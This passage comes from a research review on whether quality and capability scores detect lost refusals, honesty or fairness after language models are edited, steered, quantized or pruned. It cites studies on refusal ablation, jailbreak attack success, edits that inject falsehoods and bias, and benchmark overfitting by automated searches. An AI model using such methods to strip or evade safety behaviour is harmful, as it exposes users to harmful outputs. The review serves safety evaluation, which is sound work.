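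Li and colleagues found a much closer relationship between overlap and attack success, but they looked only at overlap with the refusal direction. Raj combined many pairs of traits, and most of the effects were small. The second trait moved by an average of only 0.6 to 1.6 points at six of the seven depths and 3.6 points at the other, so noise could hide much of any pattern. Overlap may be a useful warning about refusal, but it can't replace testing the other traits.

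### Adding behavior to the limits

Protecting behavior as well as capability is a more promising improvement. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, while editing models so that they would stop lying on command. They gave each model pairs of prompts that asked the same question, with one prompt ordering a false answer and the other a truthful one. They then looked for weights whose inputs were much more active under the order to lie, and shrank, deleted or reversed the highest-scoring 4% in each weight matrix.

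An edit had to meet three conditions on the data used for selection. Perplexity had to stay below 1.15 times the original model's. On control items, where the instructions asked for honesty, the share of honest answers could not fall by 5 points or more. The last condition checked true and false statements separately, so that an edit couldn't pass by making a model answer "false" to everything.

The edit did what they wanted. When ordered to deceive, Llama 3.1 8B gave honest answers 87.7% of the time, up from 31.0%. The published average for five models rose from 63.0% to 84.9%. (The main table lists a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the average for the edited models fits the 1-billion-parameter version in the appendices.)

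The edited models had met all three conditions, yet further tests found substantial losses:

| Test | Average change in points | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −3.4 | −8.4 (Llama) |
| MMLU questions the original had answered correctly | −12.9 | −31.9 (Llama) |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | −6.2 | −12.0 (Phi-4-mini) |
| Fulfilling legitimate requests for false statements | −10.9 | −28.7 (Llama) |

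The second row is worse than the first partly because it leaves out questions the original model got wrong, so new right answers can't offset new wrong ones. The models also wrote out their answers in the second test, while the first test compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

The last row covers stories, role-play and "what if" questions. A novelist who wants a character to insist on something false might now get a correction. Llama's compliance with role-play requests fell from 98% to 54%. The edited models refused no more than 3% of all these requests, so a count of refusals would not have shown the change.

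Protecting honesty on the control items didn't protect it in every setting. In a separate experiment with the same type of edit, the researchers put a false answer into the conversation and asked the question again. Falcon3 3B gave the true answer 58.4% of the time before editing and 51.3% after. The researchers also edited models to reduce sexist answers, selecting only edits that met a requirement to keep following harmless style instructions. On the test set, Llama and Qwen still got worse at following such instructions.

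An edit can remain useful under extra limits. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated their selection with MMLU losses capped at 2 points, their edit beat the best alternative on the main lying benchmark by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 6.6 without the cap.

A minimum standard for writing quality can also miss a loss of capability. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models hidden instructions to conceal a mistake and tried to restore honesty by steering. They chose the setting with the best honesty score among those that kept coherence at or above 90% of its level under honest instructions. A language model judged coherence, which meant fluent, grammatical and well-organized writing.

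One method added a fixed vector to every token. The other two acted only on tokens whose activations fell on the "dishonest" side of a threshold. Of these, the target method moved such tokens to a set point, and the mirror method moved them in proportion to their distance from the threshold. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Steering method | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
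| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

All three methods met the coherence limit, but the one that restored the most honesty lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues explain that many ordinary prompts, including MMLU questions, fall on the "dishonest" side of Llama's threshold, so the method altered text that needed no correction. In Qwen3.6 27B, the same method changed the score by at most about 0.6 points.

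Llama scored 90.5 for coherence when steered against toxic language with a fixed vector at strength 3, close to the 93.5 it scored under harmless instructions. But when the vector was applied three layers later, the steered model beat the unsteered one only 6% of the time in a comparison on ordinary requests.

Meeting a cap is therefore good evidence that the score has not fallen by more than the limit on questions like those in the named tests, asked in the same format. It is much weaker evidence about anything else, whether the named tests measure capability or behavior.

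### Tuning on the approval tests

Even that evidence weakens if the developer used the same questions to choose the modification. Suppose a developer tries 20 edits that all do slightly too much damage, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Similar edits tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure, but the developer will still tend to pick whichever edit was luckiest.

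In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add that later attempts build on earlier results, so the search adapts to the test questions. In their experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Under existing acceptance methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on new data. Sun and colleagues' method made no such errors. It reported to the language model only which change, if any, had passed, and it required stronger evidence as the search went on. Its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The same statistical problem applies to language models, although they are far more complex than a classification program.

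Holding back some questions helps only if they differ enough from the ones used for tuning. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automated searches for better software around a language model, and attributed an average of 89% of the gains to overfitting. Some of the resulting programs contained recipes that exploited how the benchmark's questions were constructed. Such recipes also work on held-out questions constructed the same way. For a sycophancy test, changing only the topics may not be enough, so the developer should also change the wording and the form of the conversation.

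A search can also exploit the scoring rule. In *Weight Coding* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, the researchers made a deliberately destructive edit that removed the differences between items. The score rose from 0.626 to 0.639 because the evaluator ranked the right item above any item it tied with. They fixed this by counting ties against the right item.

Reusing a test doesn't always do much harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, which found little substantial overfitting even though competitors repeatedly tested against the same data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues widened their range of strengths after seeing their first test results, but they kept selecting on separate data, and the average rate of honest answers rose by less than a point.

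The danger is greater when the test is small and the search is automated. Tests of behavior often have only about a hundred prompts. Heretic searches automatically, guided by the refusal count and KL divergence, and publishers such as DreamFast then report those same numbers as evidence of quality. A fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate. If the model fails on those and the developer tunes it again, the next version needs another fresh set.

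## Do edits to single facts weaken safety?

Refusal ablation and the edit against lying on command are meant to change a model's behavior across many requests. A knowledge edit is meant to change only one fact, so any later change in refusals or honesty would clearly be a side effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that a few dozen edits can weaken a model's safety, but their data support this only weakly. There is little direct evidence about newer models and methods.

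### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, which has its own weight matrices. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, treat one of these matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. For example, when the model processes "Eiffel Tower", the first part of the block produces a pattern of activations, the key k. W turns this key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. This value helps later layers produce "Paris".

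To move the tower to Rome, the editor searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes W so that the same key retrieves v. In simplified form, ROME's new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output moves by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}$$

so a key perpendicular to k is unaffected, while one for which the fraction is 0.05 moves 5% as far as the edited fact did. That is negligible for one edit. But if 100 edits each caused such a shift in unrelated directions, the total would be about √100 × 0.05, or half the size of a full edit. This is one way that many edits about landmarks could affect a reply that has nothing to do with landmarks. The full method limits the problem by using statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text. MEMIT writes many facts at once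 and spreads the change over several layers.

### The standard checks

People who edit facts in a model run three checks, usually by comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Efficacy tests whether the model now places the tower in Rome, and generalization tests whether it still does so for reworded questions. Specificity, also called locality, tests whether answers about other subjects stay the same, so the Louvre should still be in Paris. None of these checks includes a request the model should refuse or a user who is wrong.

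The checks can miss the near-total loss of a model's abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to each of several models. In three of five combinations of model and method, MMLU fell to about the level of random guessing, while the edits still had a 100% success rate and specificity looked normal. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested nine methods on two newer models and argues that the usual checks also overstate how well the edits work.

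It can also be unclear which answers should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian or something else, so the edit might reasonably change the model's answer about Obama's nationality. Refusals are simpler, because no fact about the Eiffel Tower is a reason to start fulfilling harmful requests.

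### Did safety fall before capability?

Li, Liu and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and several other editing methods to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and to some older models. Most tests used up to 1,000 edits. In a separate test with 10,000 edits, the models produced only empty or random text. The study tested safety with TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, neither of which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements about social groups as toxic or not.

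These are some of the results for the chat models, in percent:

| Model and method | Edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ROME | 0 → 20 → 50 | 53.5 → 53.1 → 41.2 | 39.2 → 38.7 → 26.4 |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 0 → 50 → 100 | 53.5 → 53.3 → 0 | 39.2 → 38.1 → 23.5 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 0 → 50 → 100 | 45.2 → 46.8 → 44.9 | 30.2 → 28.2 → 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 0 → 100 → 1,000 | 45.2 → 47.3 → 47.3 | 30.2 → 30.4 → 29.5 |

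In Mistral, the MMLU and TruthfulQA scores collapsed at about the same number of edits, so anyone who ran MMLU would have rejected the badly damaged versions. Before the collapse, the model got only four fewer of the 817 TruthfulQA questions right after 20 ROME edits. MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, hardly affected either score in Llama 2.

MEMIT's effect on Llama 2 is the exception. After 100 edits, the chat model got 45 fewer TruthfulQA questions right, although its MMLU score barely changed. The base model's TruthfulQA score fell from 25.2% to 19.2%, while its MMLU score fell only 1.6 points. Models that editing had ruined scored about 23.5% on TruthfulQA, so a score of 19.2% suggests a tilt toward false answers rather than general damage. But the edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, so the falsehoods themselves could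 be the cause.

The ToxiGen results are much less informative. A model that gives every statement the same label scores either 43.3% or 56.7%, depending on the label, and many ruined models got exactly those scores. The original Llama 2 chat model scored 51.8%, so always choosing the more common label would have scored higher. This helps explain why some "safety" scores rose after 100 edits.

Some of the published rows also look misplaced. After ROME edits, the capability scores for Llama 2's chat version are nearly the same as those for the base version, and another method's safety scores on the base version repeat ROME's. The broad pattern in Mistral is probably sound, but the claim that dozens of edits weaken safety needs better evidence.

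### When the inserted content is harmful

To study deliberate misuse, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted false claims and stereotypes into five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. The models usually repeated the false claims even when the questions were phrased differently. When ROME inserted falsehoods about common knowledge into Llama 3 8B, the model repeated them 90% of the time when asked directly, 70% when the question was reworded and 72% when the question used another name for the subject. These results show that an inserted claim can affect answers to related questions, but they do not show that the model became less truthful in general.

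After researchers inserted a single stereotype about gender into Llama 3 8B, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. They tested it with BBQ, a set of questions about people, and counted an answer as unbiased only if it said there was not enough information. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 62.4% before editing and averaged 62.0% after the editing method ROME inserted a biased sentence. The reported GSM8K score of 99.6% is implausibly high for this model, so that part of the capability check may be faulty.

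A higher bias score could mean that the model became more prejudiced or only that it guesses more often. The edits replaced "unknown" with a specific group, which may have taught the model to guess instead of answering "unknown". The scoring counts any such guess as biased, even one that goes against the stereotype. Both changes would matter to users, but they would need different tests.

Chen and colleagues also made harmless edits that corrected factual mistakes, but they ran only the capability tests on those models, so their results can't show whether a harmless edit would also have raised the bias score. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) gives some reason to think the content of the edits was the cause. In that paper, editing one moral behavior shifted a model's choices in other scenarios, for better or worse depending on the edit. If the act of editing were the main cause,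 good and bad edits should have had similar effects.

### Do newer methods protect refusals?

AlphaEdit is designed to leave other knowledge unchanged. It collects the keys for a sample of facts and allows only changes to W that are perpendicular to those keys. In the formula above, k · q measures how much an edit disturbs another key, and AlphaEdit tries to make the corresponding disturbance zero for every key in the sample. But a sample of facts may not cover the patterns involved in refusing. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), the protection is also only approximate in practice, so some of the original knowledge is still lost.

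Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made up to 10,000 edits and ran XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Its abilities also collapsed. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 and its BoolQ score from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The study therefore did not reproduce the earlier finding that safety weakens after dozens of edits, and capability tests would have caught the eventual failure.

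But this result comes from one model, and the stable XSTest score may be misleading. The edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, possibly because of a software fault, and incoherent replies are hard to classify as refusals or answers. Specificity on CounterFact had also fallen from 89.5% to 69.0% by then. The study also tested GPT-J and GPT2-XL, but those models had no safety training, so their results are weak evidence about how edits affect refusals.

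Protection also varies between models. When Anand used AlphaEdit on Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU fell from 62.8% to 27.5% after 1,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan had found that 99.8% of edits succeeded in the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B after 2,000 edits, but this doesn't show that the model kept its general abilities, because edit success also looked perfect in Anand's ruined models.

Few studies have directly tested refusal after editing. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) measured attack success on edited models, but only with ROME and Llama 2. Newer methods are often judged on capability instead. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) used four general tasks, including summarization, to look for side effects. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) made 100 medical edits and found that AlphaEdit preserved most general scores, while MEMIT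 made Llama models collapse. These capability results don't show whether the edited models still refuse harmful requests.

### Side effects on trust and values

Two recent studies found changes in dispositions other than refusal. Anand tested whether editing affects a model's judgment about which documents to believe. The questions were about facts the edits had not changed, and each came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Its MMLU score fell by only 2.3 points, and its perplexity rose from 9.8 to 11.5.

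General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anand ranked the model's choices between a document and its own memory by confidence, then averaged the error rate while adding less confident choices. MEMIT raised this average by 10.2 points. Random weight changes severe enough to cut MMLU to 37.3% raised it less, by 8.8 points.

Anand's main example is a model edited with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Its MMLU score didn't change, but its accuracy with the three documents fell to 47.1%. Its perplexity also tripled, so an ordinary perplexity check would have detected a problem. The MEMIT result is therefore better evidence of a change that the usual scores understate.

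In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) found changes in the base version of Llama 3 8B after only ten ROME edits. Its scores on yes-or-no questions about values and personality barely changed. The researchers then had one language model read pairs of longer answers and describe how the edited and original versions differed. A second model used each description to identify which version had written new answers.

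For the questions about values and personality, an average of 41 of 135 descriptions passed this test. They distinguished the versions only modestly better than chance, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The procedure doesn't always find differences, since it validated none on these questions for another modified model.

According to a summary of the validated descriptions, the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. That would be an important side effect, but the summary itself was not tested statistically. The edited model also often ignored the question and wrote about Albanian or Soviet politics instead. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital, so the edited content was probably leaking into unrelated answers. Ignoring the question could also be a sign of general damage to the model.

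### Could the falsehood itself be the cause?

Besides harmful content and the act of editing, harmless falsehoods can change a model's behavior. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers to ordinary questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general ability.

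The researchers then taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 facts about real events. Matching versions trained on the true facts stayed at the original rate of misaligned answers, so training alone was not the cause. A linear probe measured how strongly each model still represented the true fact:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false ones}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated prompts}}$$

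All the models stated the false fact, but those that retained more belief in the true fact gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one outlier. Presenting the falsehood as part of a coherent imagined world made the model more likely to accept it and reduced misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

This matters for ROME because its edits may hide an old fact instead of erasing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a single sparse mask on the edited model restored the original answer for over 80% of the edits used to train the mask and 70% of the others. A ROME-edited model might therefore state a fact that conflicts with what it still represents, as in the worst cases Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. But they used LoRA, so it is still unknown whether ROME or MEMIT causes the same problem.

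It also complicates the earlier results, because CounterFact's edits insert false claims. Anand's random changes help rule out general damage, but not the effect of learning 1,000 falsehoods. A better experiment would use the same editor to insert equal numbers of true updates, harmless falsehoods and harmful claims into separate copies of a model. If true updates reduced refusals more than random weight changes of the same size, editing itself would be the likely cause. The true updates should describe events after the model's training ended, so that the model doesn't already know them.

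## Do compressed copies keep the original's refusals?

Compressing a model by quantization adds no new facts, true or false, so it avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the editing studies. Nobody intends it to reduce refusals, either. Quantization is also probably the most common weight change apart from further training, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that it rose fivefold in download records through August 2025. Publishers usually approve compressed copies based on quality scores, so these copies allow the most direct test of whether such scores can replace a safety test.

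### Quality held while refusals fell

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, ran that test on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Forty combinations were GGUF versions, from 16 bits down to about 2. The other 11 were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to limit rounding damage. AWQ protects the weights that matter most on the sample, and GPTQ offsets each rounding error by adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded.

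Three scores measured quality on tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. BERTScore compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference text, ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences, and a coherence score compares sentence embeddings. The safety tests covered jailbreaks, truthfulness, social bias and refusal of harmful requests.

Kadadekar counted a copy as a hidden failure if quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this rule. A tenth came close, with a quality loss slightly above 2 points:

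| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
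| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K (2-bit) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K (2-bit) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.27 points in quality, so a publisher who tolerates a 2-point loss would approve it. But its refusal rate fell by 61.82 points, which means 136 fewer refusals if the test used 220 requests, which would fit all the refusal figures in the table. A publisher who runs safety tests only on copies with suspicious quality scores would miss this. By contrast, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught them.

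The exact losses depend on which model labels the refusals. Kadadekar used one language model as the main judge and had a second, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, though no person checked the labels. The second judge's labels changed none of the ten classifications. But by the main judge's labels, no 3-bit copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, which would put the 3-bit Llama below the 10-point threshold.

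### Is rounding the whole cause?

The rise in BERTScore is a reason for caution, because rounding a model's weights rarely makes its writing much better. Something else may have changed too. The GGUF copies ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. For two of the six models, the baseline seems to have been an 8-bit GGUF copy, because the published counts include six copies in every lower GGUF format but only four other 8-bit copies. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons for those two models changed the software as well as the format. A different chat template could also contribute, as with Fafuła's ablated Gemma.

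Four-bit precision alone probably doesn't explain the largest losses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 1B in NF4, another 4-bit format. The share of 520 harmful requests that it didn't refuse rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Kadadekar's much larger losses could come from the AWQ and GPTQ methods, the particular files or the software. The quality scores could mislead users in any of these cases, because people who switch to such a copy often switch software too.

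### Why the correlations changed sign

Kadadekar also asked whether higher-quality copies were generally safer, and calculated the correlation between quality and safety scores across each model's copies. All 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score, counting raw scores and changes from the baseline separately, correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in at least one other. For example, BERTScore and refusals rose together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

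Combining results from different models can hide such a conflict. Suppose three copies of model A score 80, 78 and 76 for quality and refuse 90%, 85% and 80% of harmful requests. Three copies of model B score 70, 72 and 74 and refuse 60%, 50% and 40%. Across all six copies, the correlation between quality and refusal rate is 0.77, which suggests that better quality means more refusals. But among the copies of model B, the one with the highest quality score refuses the least. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within a group.

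The count of 36 out of 36 is only weak evidence that the relationship between quality and safety really reverses from model to model. If the two were unrelated, the sign of each model's correlation would be like a coin toss, and six models would show a mix of signs 97% of the time. Each correlation is also based on only a handful of copies. The result is still a good reason not to use quality as a substitute for safety, since a score unrelated to safety would be no more useful than one whose relationship to it reverses.

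### Many compressed copies changed little

All ten cases came from AWQ, GPTQ or the two lowest GGUF precisions. The milder GGUF formats, including Q4_K_M, the ordinary 4-bit format in llama.cpp's table, did much better:

| Format | Copies | Hidden failures | Largest change in refusals (main judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M | 22 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
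| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near case | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Even AWQ and GPTQ don't always make a model much less safe. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma 7B's share of safe replies rose by less than a percentage point with either method. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell by 2.6 points with AWQ and 4.6 with GPTQ.

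Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters and checked the automatic labels against human ones. They estimate that NF4 compression raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled by 2.6 percentage points overall. A phrase-matching detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, so phrase matching can overstate the damage. The detector's results also varied widely between models, with an 18.5-point fall for SmolLM2 1.7B and almost no change for several others.

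Refusal rates can also change in either direction. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 1.7% on a test of medical knowledge at 4 bits, the smallest loss of the five models, but became substantially less likely to refuse harmful medical requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose by 5.6%. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, likewise found that shifts at 4 bits can occur in either direction.

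Most of these models are small. Kadadekar's largest had about 7 billion parameters, and the results provide little evidence about models with 70 billion or more.

### A cheap warning score

In copies that lost refusals, the remaining refusals also tended to change. They became longer and their openings more varied, where the original might have begun nearly all of them with the same few words. Kadadekar turned this into a warning score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It compares four features of the refusals before and after compression:

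- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- their average length

The size of each change is rescaled from 0 to 1 across the study's copies, giving φᵢ, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i$$

The risk score gives larger weights wᵢ to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The copy scored 0.43, above the 0.40 threshold for high risk.

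With a cut-off of 0.10, the score put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group and flagged the other 22, including all ten hidden or near-hidden failures. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-offs using these same copies. Recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, though this doesn't test the choice of features or cut-offs. Kadadekar found no public collection of refusals from compressed copies of one model to test the score on, and advises recalibrating it before using it elsewhere.

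A much simpler rule, flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K copy, does almost as well on this data. It also catches all ten, and flags 23 copies to the score's 22. The score might still help tell good AWQ copies from bad ones, but here it flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. It also saves little work, mainly in grading, because the tester must already have the copy's replies to harmful requests.

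### The refusal direction can stay put while refusals fall

Kadadekar tested whether damage to the refusal direction explained the lost refusals in the AWQ and GPTQ copies, and found that the direction had barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost more than half of their refusals. Neurons that responded most strongly to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this ratio didn't distinguish the failing copies from the rest.

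Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had linked movement of this direction to lost safety. They pruned half the weights of two Llama chat models. One method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. The other, Wanda, also considers how active each weight's input is on sample text. For each pruned model, they measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, sent plainly and with a string of characters designed to defeat refusals:

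| Model | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests | With adversarial string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general sample | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general sample | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

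Pruned models were generally easier to attack, but how far the refusal direction moved was a poor predictor of how much refusal was lost. In two pruned versions of Llama 2, the direction's similarity to the original was almost the same (0.34 and 0.35), yet one version fulfilled 60% of plain harmful requests and the other 17%. In Llama 3, the version whose direction moved less was more vulnerable. The sample text used for pruning may matter more, since in both models the Wanda version pruned with a sample of refusals resisted adversarial strings better.

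In quantized versions of the same models, the similarity was at least 0.99, and Chhabra and Khalili concluded that quantization preserves safety. But they measured attack success only in the pruned models and relied on earlier studies for the quantized ones. Kadadekar's copies show that a stable direction does not guarantee stable refusals.

Both sets of measurements can be correct, because cosine similarity compares only the angle between two directions. It doesn't show how far a harmful request pushes the activations along the direction, or whether later layers still turn that push into a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation along the refusal direction exceeds 0.5. If compression lowers a request's activation from 0.7 to 0.4, the model stops refusing it even though the direction hasn't changed. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates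 recognizing danger from refusing, since a model can do the first without the second.

### Compressing the working memory

A model can also lose refusals when its KV cache is quantized, even if its weights haven't changed. For every token in a conversation, each layer stores two lists of numbers in this cache, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. (These keys are not the ones used in knowledge editing.) The cache grows with the conversation, so operators often quantize it. They do this in the software that runs the model, so tests of a checkpoint may not apply to the service built on it.

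Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of former refusals that become compliance:

$$\text{ConditionalFlip} = \frac{\text{requests refused before and fulfilled after}}{\text{requests refused before}}$$

With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% (about 4 of 484). Gemma 2 9B kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits.

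Mistral is the clearest example of a failure that the usual perplexity check would miss, because its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so the check would have rejected that setting, and some of its "compliance" may have been of little use. Among larger models, Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals at 4 bits, but Qwen 2.5 72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

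The measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so random changes in labels can only raise it. It also misses new refusals. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B fulfilled 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Together, these figures show that the model could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones, though the first figure alone suggests that it had become more permissive. Results can also depend on the grader. Abbas and colleagues describe a study of Qwen 2.5 3B in which cache compression reduced refusals according to phrase matching but not according to a trained classifier.

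Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to a few positions in the keys and values that hold unusually large numbers. Suppose one position spans a range of 150, and a 4-bit quantizer divides it into 15 steps of 10. Another position, which helps the model refuse, varies only between −2 and 2, so all its values round to zero. Giving smaller groups of positions their own scale would preserve these small differences. In Mistral, this cut the share of lost refusals from 15.2% to 7.3%. It hardly helped Qwen, but keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits reduced Qwen's losses from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

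### Bias can flip without changing the average

Compression can also change whether a model declines to guess about people. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized copies of each of ten models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and tested them on 13 sets of questions about social bias. They counted flips between biased and unbiased answers as well as flips between right and wrong ones, which Dutta and colleagues had counted.

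On one set of conversations, 21% of replies flipped even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two multiple-choice sets, 13–14% of answers changed. The 21% is less certain because a language model graded the conversations but not the multiple-choice answers, and on some of the written tests only 40–55% of the changes it reported were real.

Answers the original model gave with low confidence were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as those it gave with high confidence. Overall bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of comparisons for 8-bit copies and in 9–13% for 4-bit copies, depending on the method. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

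An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across the quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points while those about men rose by 7 points. The paper reports a spread of up to 33 points within one model, but the two figures behind it, −14.1 and +18.6, come from different models.

Pruning can produce a larger and more one-sided change. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from three models, then asked 12,148 questions for which the right answer was that there wasn't enough information:

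| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |

With a 10% limit on the rise in perplexity, the pruned Phi and Gemma would have failed, even though their rates of stereotyped answers barely changed, and the pruned Mistral would have passed.

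## How can a real shift be told from noise?

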